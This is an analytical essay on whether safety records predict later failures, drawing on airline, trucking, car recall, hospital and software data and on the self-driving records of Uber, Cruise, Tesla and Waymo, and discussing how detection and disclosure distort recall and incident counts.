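This doesn't prove that the airlines were equally safe, because 15 fatal accidents in a decade are too few to reveal even fairly large differences. If seven airlines flew equally often and one was twice as dangerous as each of the others, that airline would still have two or fewer of the 15 accidents about 24 percent of the time. If all seven were equally safe, any given airline would have four or more about 16 percent of the time. Anyone judging self-driving car companies or AI labs by a handful of serious incidents faces the same difficulty.

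Minor accidents are more common than fatal ones, but they didn't help identify the dangerous airlines. From 1990 to early 1996, airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents had slightly lower death rates.

Differences between types of airline were easier to find, so a passenger would have learned more from an airline's type than from its individual record. Large American jet airlines had lower accident rates than small regional ones, and airlines from rich countries had lower rates than those from poorer countries. Some researchers also found higher rates among new airlines, though experts disagreed about how those researchers had grouped the airlines.

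### Where past records do predict

Trucking provides better evidence that safety problems persist, because it has many more companies and crashes. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, tested a government system that used past safety data to identify dangerous trucking companies in 2004, comparing its selections with crashes through 2005. The system was about 83 percent better than random selection at finding companies with a high crash risk. GAO found that statistical models did even better than the system, which used weights chosen by experts and counted recent crashes twice as heavily as older ones.

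GAO reviewed a successor system in 2014 and was less confident about it, because companies broke most of the rules too rarely for the violations to show a strong link with crash risk. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that, in the regulator's own analysis, companies flagged as high-risk had more than twice the national average crash rate. But the regulator said the system was not designed to predict an individual company's crashes. A doubled risk is more useful for deciding which companies to inspect than for judging any one of them.

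The OSHA research also suggests that there are better ways to forecast injuries than looking for the worst past records. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that OSHA had been targeting workplaces with the worst injury records. It could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same budget by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would do the most good. Choosing those with the highest predicted injuries would have worked almost as well. Past injuries help predict future ones, but a workplace that had a terrible year may already be returning to normal.

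The closest thing to the missing test is a study of medical device factories. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared seven years of inspections with later recalls and found that inspection results reliably predicted them. Inspectors can see poor procedures before they hurt anyone, so the prediction doesn't depend on waiting for rare disasters. Inspection results also come closer than recall counts to measuring shortcuts, because inspectors look directly at how a factory works.

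Inspection results became unreliable when the same inspector kept returning. Compared with an inspector's first visit to a factory, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third, regardless of what the inspection found. Inspectors may have become less alert or more trusting as they got to know a factory. Ball, Siemsen and Shah recommend rotating inspectors.

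This is good evidence that a factory's current weaknesses predict its next recalls, but weaker evidence that those weaknesses last for years or spread to the company's other factories. A company could have one badly run factory and several good ones, just as an AI lab could rush one product team's work but not another's.

### Toyota before and after 2009

Toyota's recalls in 2009 and early 2010 would have been hard to predict from the company's record. Toyota had built its reputation on reliable cars, and *Examining Vehicle Recalls in an Increasingly Competitive and Complex Automotive Environment*, a trade article from Process Excellence Network, still described it as a leader in quality as it faced its largest recall. The company recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick. A crash near San Diego in August 2009, involving a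 trapped accelerator in a Lexus, had killed four people.

Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, told Congress in February 2010 that the company had confused its traditional priorities of safety first, quality second and volume third, and that he feared "the pace at which we have grown may have been too quick". Toyota had overtaken General Motors as the world's largest car maker in 2008. If Toyoda was right, the company had changed since it earned its good record, and its growth rate would have been a better warning than its past recalls.

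Toyoda had reason to prefer this explanation, since growing too fast sounds more forgivable than hiding a defect. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation and admitted that it had misled the public about the problems. Toyota also had a more specific warning than its pace of growth, because in 2007 it had recalled 55,000 floor mats that could trap the accelerator. Both the company and the regulator therefore knew of the danger by 2009.

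Kalaignanam and colleagues found no sign that sharing parts, designs and factories between models made cars less reliable, although some people blamed Toyota's habit of doing this.

After the recalls, Toyota set up a global quality committee and gave its regional operations more say in safety decisions. Its later history doesn't clearly support either hypothesis. In December 2023 an outside panel found that Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, had cheated on safety tests for dozens of models, mostly since 2014. The panel blamed excessively tight development schedules. Daihatsu had its own managers and engineers, so its conduct is weak evidence of how carefully Toyota was testing its own cars. But in June 2024 Toyota admitted irregularities in the certification tests of seven of its own models, while maintaining that the cars were safe to drive.

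## What recall and incident counts measure

Outsiders usually judge companies by counts of recalls, accidents or reported errors. The fourth premise of the argument from rushed launches is that these counts track the shortcuts companies took.

A count can rise because products got worse. It can also rise because more people used them, because the maker looked harder for defects, or because it admitted to more of the defects it found. As a formula:

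count = exposure × defect rate × share detected × share disclosed

Shortcuts before release should mainly raise the defect rate. But a company that skimps on testing may also skimp on monitoring its products after release. It would then detect a smaller share of its defects, which would lower its recall and incident counts.

Take two invented car makers and suppose that each recall fixes one defect:

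| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road | 1 million | 1 million |
| Defects | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 60% |
| Recalls | 80 | 60 |
| Defects left unfixed | 20 | 140 |

Maker A has half as many defects as maker B but a third more recalls. B's customers have seven times as many unfixed defects as A's, including 40 that B knows about. If careful makers were generally like A and careless ones like B, a high recall count would be evidence of care.

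Real companies may not differ this much. The safer maker looks worse only if the difference in the share of defects the companies find and admit outweighs the difference in their defect rates. Here A recalls 80 percent of its defects and B recalls 30 percent, so A's share is about 2.7 times B's, while B's defect rate is only twice A's. An outsider can't tell from the recall count alone whether the maker with more recalls is the safer one.

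### Defects that stay out of the count

General Motors (GM) took about ten years to recall cars with a lethal ignition switch defect. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. That also disabled the power steering and airbags. GM had complaints about stalling by 2004, when the Cobalt went on sale, and in 2005 it told dealers to advise customers to remove heavy items from their key rings. It recalled the first cars only in February 2014. The recall soon grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

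Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience, partly because they did not realise it disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing its part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to work out why only the older cars had the problem. NHTSA staff considered opening an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but the agency decided against it.

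In 2015 GM admitted that it had kept the defect from the regulator between about spring 2012 and the recall. So for most of the decade GM failed to detect the defect, because nobody had put the facts together, and for the last two years it failed to disclose it. These two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, because a company can avoid knowing about a defect by not investigating it.

GM's recall count jumped once the company started looking for defects. It appointed more safety investigators, reviewed old problems, and finished 2014 with 77 recalls covering about 30 million vehicles, according to Dealership Guy (2026), a car-trade newsletter. Judged by recalls alone, 2014 looks like GM's worst year, even though that was when the company began to deal with its defects.

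Companies also have some choice about when to announce a recall. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes another one more likely. In a common version, the rate of recalls at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier recalls, at times tᵢ. Each recall raises the rate by α, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. If recalls were independent, α would be zero.

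Mukherjee and colleagues found that 73 percent of recalls came in clusters. A cluster formed after 16 days without any announcements and lasted 34 days on average, with seven or eight more recalls after the first. The stock market penalty for the first recall was up to 67 percent larger than for the later ones, and the later ones benefited most if they followed quickly. A company with a recall to announce therefore has a reason to wait for another company to announce one first.

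Some clusters may have innocent causes, such as several makers buying the same faulty part and recalling their cars within days of each other. Investors may react less to the later recalls because they already expected them. Clusters last only about a month, so they probably distort monthly comparisons much more than annual ones. But if a company waits to announce a recall, its customers spend longer driving cars with a known defect.

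News coverage also seems to affect how many cars companies recall. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, Astvansh, Wang and Shi followed 22 makes in the United States from 2009 to 2020. When the number of stories about the safety of a make's cars rose from one a month to nine, the number of cars it voluntarily recalled the next month, relative to its sales, rose by 75 percent of the average. The effect appeared only for serious defects, and not for recalls that began after the regulator had opened an investigation, which the study counts as involuntary even if the regulator never ordered them.

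Recalls attract news stories, so Astvansh and colleagues needed coverage that the company's own defects had not caused. They used reports of environmental, social and governance problems at similar car makers, assuming that such reports draw journalists' attention to the whole group but don't otherwise affect a company's recalls. That assumption is doubtful if a rival's problem was itself a safety defect, because the company might check its own cars for the same fault or join a cluster of recalls. But if even part of the estimated effect of coverage on recalls is real, a company that journalists watch closely will recall more cars than an equally flawed company that they ignore.

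Lobbying may reduce recall counts. *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (Singh, 2021) estimates that an extra $417,000 or so of lobbying by a car company was associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and an extra $1.55 million with one fewer recall required by the regulator. Singh estimates that an average recall costs about $12 million, so avoiding a voluntary recall through lobbying would be roughly 30 times cheaper than carrying it out. That is hard to believe as a general rule, since companies would presumably lobby more until the return shrank. Singh also found that car makers were more willing to recall when they expected the regulator to act, so a weaker regulator could lower the count without any improvement in the cars.

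### Ford's record

Ford issued 153 recalls in the United States in 2025, covering 12,958,128 vehicles (Kalmowitz, 2026, *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs*). The previous single-year record was GM's 77, and Ford had issued 66 in 2024 (Carscoops, 2025).

In *Ford Update on Quality and Recalls*, Ford's chief operating officer, Galhotra (2025), attributed the rise to a more intensive search for defects. He wrote that the company had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts in two years and was testing more critical parts until they failed. It was also applying its new standards to older models, where it found some defects that nobody had reported.

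Ford was also required to review its past recalls under a settlement with NHTSA. In November 2024 it agreed to a $165 million penalty, the second largest the agency had ever imposed, for recalling cars with faulty rear-view cameras too slowly and giving the agency incomplete information. NHTSA had contacted Ford about complaints in July 2020, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*. Ford disclosed high failure rates the next month and recalled more than 620,000 vehicles in September. Ford disputed the agency's findings, but it had to review three years of recalls and file new ones if the originals had missed any affected vehicles. The settlement therefore probably contributed to the record.

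Some defects also appear in the count more than once. Kelley Blue Book (2025) reported that by July 2025 Ford had repeated 33 earlier recalls because its audits had found cars without the software updates meant to fix them. Dealers had returned the cars to their owners believing that the updates were installed. AutoGuide's *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued* reports about 40 recalls linked to incomplete or unverifiable software fixes for the whole year. Fortune (2025) described another case, in which a recall for fuel injectors that could crack and cause a fire replaced three earlier recalls, and Ford still had no permanent repair.

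Subtracting all 40 software repeats leaves about 113 recalls, still almost one and a half times GM's old record. The repeats matter too, because they mean Ford's earlier repairs had failed or Ford couldn't confirm they had worked.

By 9 November 2026 Ford had issued 85 recalls that year, far fewer than in 2025, but they covered more than 14.2 million vehicles, according to Daily Voice's *Crash, Injury Risks Prompt Several Ford Recalls Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2026). Ford's year therefore looks better than 2025 by number of recalls but worse by number of vehicles. Nearly a third of the vehicles were in one recall of 4.38 million trucks, vans and SUVs, whose software could disable a trailer's lights and brakes. Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026) lists both that recall and one of eight Explorers with badly bonded windscreens, and each counts as one recall.

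If Ford is mainly clearing a backlog of old defects, its newer cars should need fewer recalls than its older ones did at the same age. The evidence so far is mixed. Some of the largest recalls of 2026 involved old models, including 1.39 million F-150 pickups from 2015 to 2017. *Ford is Celebrating Huge Quality Strides* (Conway, 2026) reports that Ford also ranked first among mainstream brands that year in the market-research firm J.D. Power's survey of problems in new cars. But that survey covers annoyances of all kinds, most of them unrelated to safety.

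New defects have also kept appearing. In July 2026 Ford recalled about 80,000 nearly new SUVs because a seat motor from a new supplier could make the driver's seat recline by itself. Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year With A Driver's Seat* (2026) reported that Ford had by then issued 61 of the American industry's 226 recalls that year, covering just over half of the recalled vehicles. Ford probably searches for defects more thoroughly than its rivals and also has a real quality problem. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes, because they don't know how many defects its rivals would find if they searched as hard.

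### Hospitals, airlines and software

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on detection because researchers can compare incident reports with patients' records. Classen and colleagues (2011) did this for 795 patients at three American hospitals. Reviewers searched the records for signs of trouble, such as an antidote to a drug overdose, and found 354 cases in which treatment had harmed a patient. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. In 2012, the federal health department's inspector general found that such systems captured about 14 percent of cases of harm.

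When hospitals report such a small share of cases, a modest change in reporting can affect the count more than a change in safety does. If a hospital goes from reporting 14 percent of cases to 28 percent, its count doubles even if the number of patients harmed stays the same.

Amy Edmondson, who studies teamwork, ran into this problem in a 1996 study of eight units in two hospitals. She expected the well-led units to make fewer drug errors, but they had more detected errors, and the rates differed about tenfold between units. An interviewer who did not know the rates found that staff talked openly about mistakes in the units with high rates and were more afraid of blame in the units with low ones. With only eight units and an unknown number of undetected errors, the study can't prove that the open units were safer, but it gives a good reason not to assume that they were more dangerous.

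Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern among acute hospitals in England. Staff at hospitals that filed more incident reports tended to have a better opinion of their hospital's safety culture. But reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates, so a high count wasn't a reliable sign of either danger or safety.

Better reporting probably doesn't explain why Barnett and Wang found slightly lower death rates at American airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents. If it did, the correlation should be most negative for minor incidents, which are the easiest to leave out. Instead, the correlations ranged from about −0.1 for incidents to about −0.3 for serious non-fatal accidents, which airlines can hardly conceal.

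With so few airlines, the true correlations could all be zero. Many common mishaps, such as turbulence injuries and ground collisions, also have different causes from fatal crashes, so they might be a poor guide to crash risk even if every airline reported them perfectly.

AI has sharply increased the detection of software flaws. Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Software is unlikely to have become twice as flawed in a year, and much of the code in use is more than a year old.

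The proportion of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. If AI had mostly been finding trivial flaws, the proportion should have fallen. So the danger to users may have grown, even though the rise in recorded flaws is mainly due to better detection.

### More informative counts

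The easiest way to improve these counts is to divide them by exposure. In Dealership Guy's figures for 2025, Toyota issued far fewer recalls than Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, but recalled more vehicles. The last column of this table divides the number of vehicles recalled by each company's American sales in 2024, about 2.1 million for Ford, 2.3 million for Toyota and 1.3 million for Stellantis.

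| | Recalls in 2025 | Vehicles recalled | Vehicles recalled per vehicle sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 153 | 12.96 million | 6.2 |
| Toyota | 15 | 3.22 million | 1.4 |
| Stellantis | 53 | 2.78 million | 2.1 |

Ford ranks worst on all three measures, but the order of the other two carmakers changes. One year's sales are a rough denominator because recalls often cover cars from many earlier years. Miles driven in the affected models would be a better one.

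Counting only severe events reduces the differences in detection and disclosure, because a death leaves official records and a near miss may not. But severe events are rare. American airlines, for example, had too few fatal crashes in a decade for anyone to rank the carriers reliably. Analysts therefore often have to choose between a large count affected by reporting differences and a count too small to separate real differences from chance.

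The time a company takes to recall a product after discovering a defect is better evidence of its priorities than the number of recalls, because the company has more control over it. Ford began investigating seats that moved on their own in the Lincoln Navigator in August 2026, after a customer complained, and filed a recall on 20 October. Ford took about four months to recall pickups with weak tailgate cables, which it had discovered in a factory test in June. GM took about ten years to recall cars with a defective ignition switch.

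American law gives car makers five working days to report a safety defect, but that period generally starts when the maker determines that the defect exists. A company can therefore delay its report by putting off that decision, and deadlines for reporting AI incidents could have the same weakness. Outsiders also often don't learn when a company first knew about a defect until after an official investigation, as with GM's switches and Ford's cameras.

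It also helps to know who found each defect. A maker that finds most of its defects in its own tests is probably searching harder than one that learns about them from customers. If there are separate lists of the defects found by the maker and by customers, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many remain undetected. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations.

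Suppose a maker's tests find 60 defects and customers independently find 40, with 30 on both lists. The tests caught 75 percent of the defects that customers found. If they caught the same proportion of all defects, the total is 60 / 0.75 = 80. At a second maker, the tests find 30 defects and customers find 40, but only 6 are on both lists. These tests caught 15 percent of the defects that customers found, so under the same assumption the estimated total is 30 / 0.15 = 200.

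The first maker knows about roughly 70 defects and the second about 64, so their recall counts could look almost the same. But the first has about 10 defects left to find and the second about 136. The method assumes the lists are independent, and it gives too low a total if the same obvious defects turn up on both. It also requires companies to publish how they found each defect, including the ones they caught themselves.

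## The race to deploy self-driving cars

The race to put self-driving cars on American roads tests the argument more closely than drugs or ordinary car recalls do. Companies largely set their own timetables and faced rivals, and outsiders could watch their behavior for years before anyone knew the results. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have the fullest public records.

### Uber

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California requires for testing autonomous vehicles. Uber argued that its cars fell outside the state's definition because each had an employee in the driver's seat (KQED). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber to apply for a permit. Two days after the launch, Uber again refused (Reuters, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016). The DMV then revoked the registrations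 of all 16 cars. Uber said it was looking for somewhere else to use them (CapRadio, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*, 2016).

One of the cars had also gone through a red light on the first day. Uber blamed the employee at the wheel. Two months later, The New York Times, citing internal documents and two employees, reported that the car had been driving itself.

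Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice and that Arizona collected no safety information from the companies testing there. By early 2017, outsiders had seen Uber dispute a rule, defy the agency enforcing it and move to a state with fewer rules.

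On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board named the car's operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip, as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's self-driving division for poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture".

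The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. When the software detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. By then it was too late to avoid hitting her, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard only to reduce the force of a collision.

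Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because the car's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. The company had no dedicated safety manager, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year.

Uber's clearest shortcut was to halve the staff in each test car. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and another recorded what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, so a person assigned only to watch the road might well have prevented the death.

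The earlier dispute in San Francisco was a better warning than Uber's crash record. NTSB records list 37 crashes involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the fatal crash, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The dispute may also have contributed to the death, because it led Uber to move its cars to Arizona, which did not monitor them. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the factors in the crash.

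Uber became more cautious after the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and stayed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. But Uber sold the division in 2020, before it had carried passengers at any scale, so nobody can tell how long its caution would have lasted.

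### Cruise

Cruise, which GM bought in 2016, got permits before launching a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021. It began charging for rides in June 2022 and was soon preparing to open in Phoenix and Austin. GM wrote in its annual report for 2022 that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", but that how fast it could expand would depend on safety.

By the summer of 2023, Cruise had recalled its software twice after crashes, and its cars had stopped in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had asked the state to set safety requirements before letting Cruise and Waymo expand. The state instead allowed both companies to sell rides around the clock. Less than a week later, Cruise was cutting its fleet after one of its cars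 collided with a fire engine and the passenger went to hospital (Tech Brew, 2023). The DMV limited Cruise to 50 cars by day and 150 by night during the DMV's investigation, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023).

Cruise published much more reassuring numbers. That year it reported 65 percent fewer collisions in its first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers would have had in similar conditions. It also said its cars had not injured a pedestrian in over five million miles before October 2023.

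On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise staff met the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the DMV learned of it from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The grounds listed in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) included unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information.

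Cruise's staff remembered the meeting differently. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The investigation found that staff had played or tried to play the full video to officials, but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted playback in three meetings. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, had known about the dragging before these meetings. Staff planned to rely on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive.

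The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its account left out GM's internal discussions. Cruise later admitted more than its lawyers had, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The company would pay a $500,000 fine over its written report to NHTSA, which left out the dragging. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day it submitted the report, so the agency had the evidence, but Cruise did not correct the report or mention the dragging in a second one ten days after the crash.

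In December 2024, GM (2024) stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money the robotaxis would need. The closure is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the cars were, since a company with the same safety record and an owner willing to fund it for longer might still be operating.

### Tesla

Tesla's early record comes mostly from Autopilot, a driver-assistance system released in 2015. Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't designed for, and that sensing hands on the wheel was a poor way to check whether drivers were paying attention. It asked six carmakers to fix both problems in their driver-assistance systems.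 By early 2020 five had replied, and the NTSB's chairman publicly complained that Tesla had not.

Relations between Tesla and the NTSB had already broken down over another fatal crash, in California in March 2018. The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation for publishing information before investigators had checked it, but Tesla said it had chosen to leave. In Florida in March 2019, a third driver died when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry, much as in 2016.

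More crashes of this kind followed, as an outsider could reasonably have predicted. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA judged Autopilot's safeguards against inattentive drivers too weak. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update with more warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation four months later, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system seemed to play a part. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing. It has since begun investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, over crashes in poor visibility and over traffic violations such as running red lights.

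These deaths can't be compared directly with Uber's one, because Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with the software on, while Uber's test cars had driven two or three million. A human driver is also responsible for the car, unlike a taxi passenger. Tesla learns of some crashes that other carmakers would miss, because its cars report many crashes to the company automatically.

Tesla's robotaxis are a separate product with a much shorter history. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million of them on the road the following year. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Within days, NHTSA asked Tesla about apparent traffic violations. Two months later, the agency opened an audit because Tesla had reported some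 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems months late. The rules required reports within one to five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began selling rides in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car met federal safety standards, and in particular how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Given its timing, the audit can't be a response to how the cars performed, but it raises the question of whether Tesla finished the checks that the rules call for. If Tesla did not, this was a rushed deployment.

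### Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It tested its cars with employees at the wheel for about eight years before removing them from some cars in Arizona, and it opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Waymo was the first of the four to reach the market, so using market order to measure rushing would rank it as the most careless, despite its years of testing.

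Quartz reported in 2018 that a Waymo test car had hit a motorway barrier in California after its only operator fell asleep and switched off the self-driving system by touching a pedal. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo, like Uber, was relying on one tired or bored person to stay alert. In 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from publishing parts of the company's permit application, including details of how it handled crashes. The DMV already had this information, so Waymo was keeping it only from the public.

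In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers covering 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had been in two crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death, whereas human drivers would have had about 13 over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 85 percent (95 percent interval, 39 to 99 percent). Waymo's cars also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

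This is the strongest safety evidence that any of the four has produced, but it has limits. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although much of the data came from crash reports that federal rules require. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so even they would be expected to have fewer than one in the study's 56.7 million miles, which is too few miles to learn much about the risk of death. The study also covered only ordinary streets, and it ended before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

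Waymo's worst regulatory trouble has since come on freeways. In June 2026, it recalled thousands of robotaxis after some had driven past signs closing entrance ramps and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The problem recurred, and in November the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV acted after three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

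Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt near the construction site, and suspended freeway driving in its other cities too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time that year Waymo had halted freeway rides in California. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a lower count, 3,871, and adds that Waymo was still working on a repair for the closed-lane fault.

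A repair for another fault also seems to have failed. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal when the bus has its stop sign out. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the agency is now questioning the recall. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

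Waymo may be having more incidents because it drives more. Its fleet has grown about sixfold since June 2024, when a recall of the whole fleet covered 672 cars, and it now operates in 15 cities. But growth alone doesn't explain why the same faults came back after Waymo had tried to repair them. Waymo is also moving faster than it did when it earned its good record, adding cities and freeways while Tesla tries to catch up, so a forecast based on its conduct in 2018 may be out of date.

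### How the forecast did

In early March 2018, just before the Tempe crash, Uber would have ranked as the most worrying company because of San Francisco, followed by Tesla because of the 2016 Autopilot crash. Cruise and Waymo would have been hard to separate, since both were testing with permits and human operators. By August 2023, before the dragging, Cruise's fast expansion and the DMV's limit on its fleet would have made it clearly more worrying than Waymo.

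| Forecast, most worrying first | Early sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Tested without a permit and defied the DMV | A pedestrian's death, partly due to poor safety culture |
| Tesla | Fatal crash with weak checks on drivers' attention | More fatal crashes and a recall of two million cars; robotaxi record still short |
| Cruise | Fast expansion, two recalls, fleet limit | A pedestrian dragged, a false report and lost permits |
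| Waymo | Long testing and gradual expansion | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but failed repairs and a freeway ban |

The four companies make six pairs, and the forecast was right about the three that include Waymo, at least if the outcome is serious harm to people. The other three would be hard to score, because there is no fair way to say whether one death in testing is worse than a concealed injury or than 13 fatal crashes over billions of miles. A random guess would have had a one in four chance of naming Waymo as the safest, so this success is not very impressive.

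The forecast also missed something. Nobody relying on Waymo's early caution would have expected California to call its cars an imminent hazard in 2026.

Luck also affected the outcomes. At the average American rate, a fleet that drove as far as Uber's test cars would have had only about a 3 percent chance of a fatal crash. That suggests Uber's cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones, but the evidence is a single crash, and people study Uber because of that crash. Cruise's worst accident began when another driver hit a pedestrian. If that had happened in front of a Waymo, it would have tested Waymo's software in a rare situation.

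The choice of companies also favours the theory, because Uber and Cruise are famous for having failed. Argo AI, a rival backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without any comparable scandal, and people seldom mention it in arguments about rushing. In a fair test, researchers would start with every company that held a testing permit in, say, 2017, rate each one's conduct without knowing what happened next, and then count the failures.

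The companies' records are hard to compare. Uber was testing prototypes, Tesla sells a system that a human supervises, and Cruise and Waymo ran taxis without drivers. NHTSA began requiring crash reports for automated vehicles only in 2021, three years after the Tempe crash. California required regular reports from companies testing there but Arizona did not, so a company could disclose less by testing in Arizona.

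### Speed, broken rules and candour

Speed of deployment was the least useful early sign of later safety failures. Waymo launched a driverless service first and has the best crash record. Tesla was years late with robotaxis but quick to give its customers driver assistance. Cruise expanded fast, but its cars failed to detect a person underneath them because of a specific gap in the software, and an outsider couldn't have known whether another six months would have closed it.

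Disregard for a rule was a better warning sign in Uber's case. It was visible 15 months before the death, and the NTSB later found the same loose attitude to rules inside the company, which applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically. Tesla's failure to answer the NTSB was a weaker sign of the same kind, because the board's recommendations are not binding. But looking for disregard of rules would not have identified Cruise, which had all its permits. Uber also got a California permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, so after that, anyone checking only its current compliance with the rule would have seen nothing wrong.

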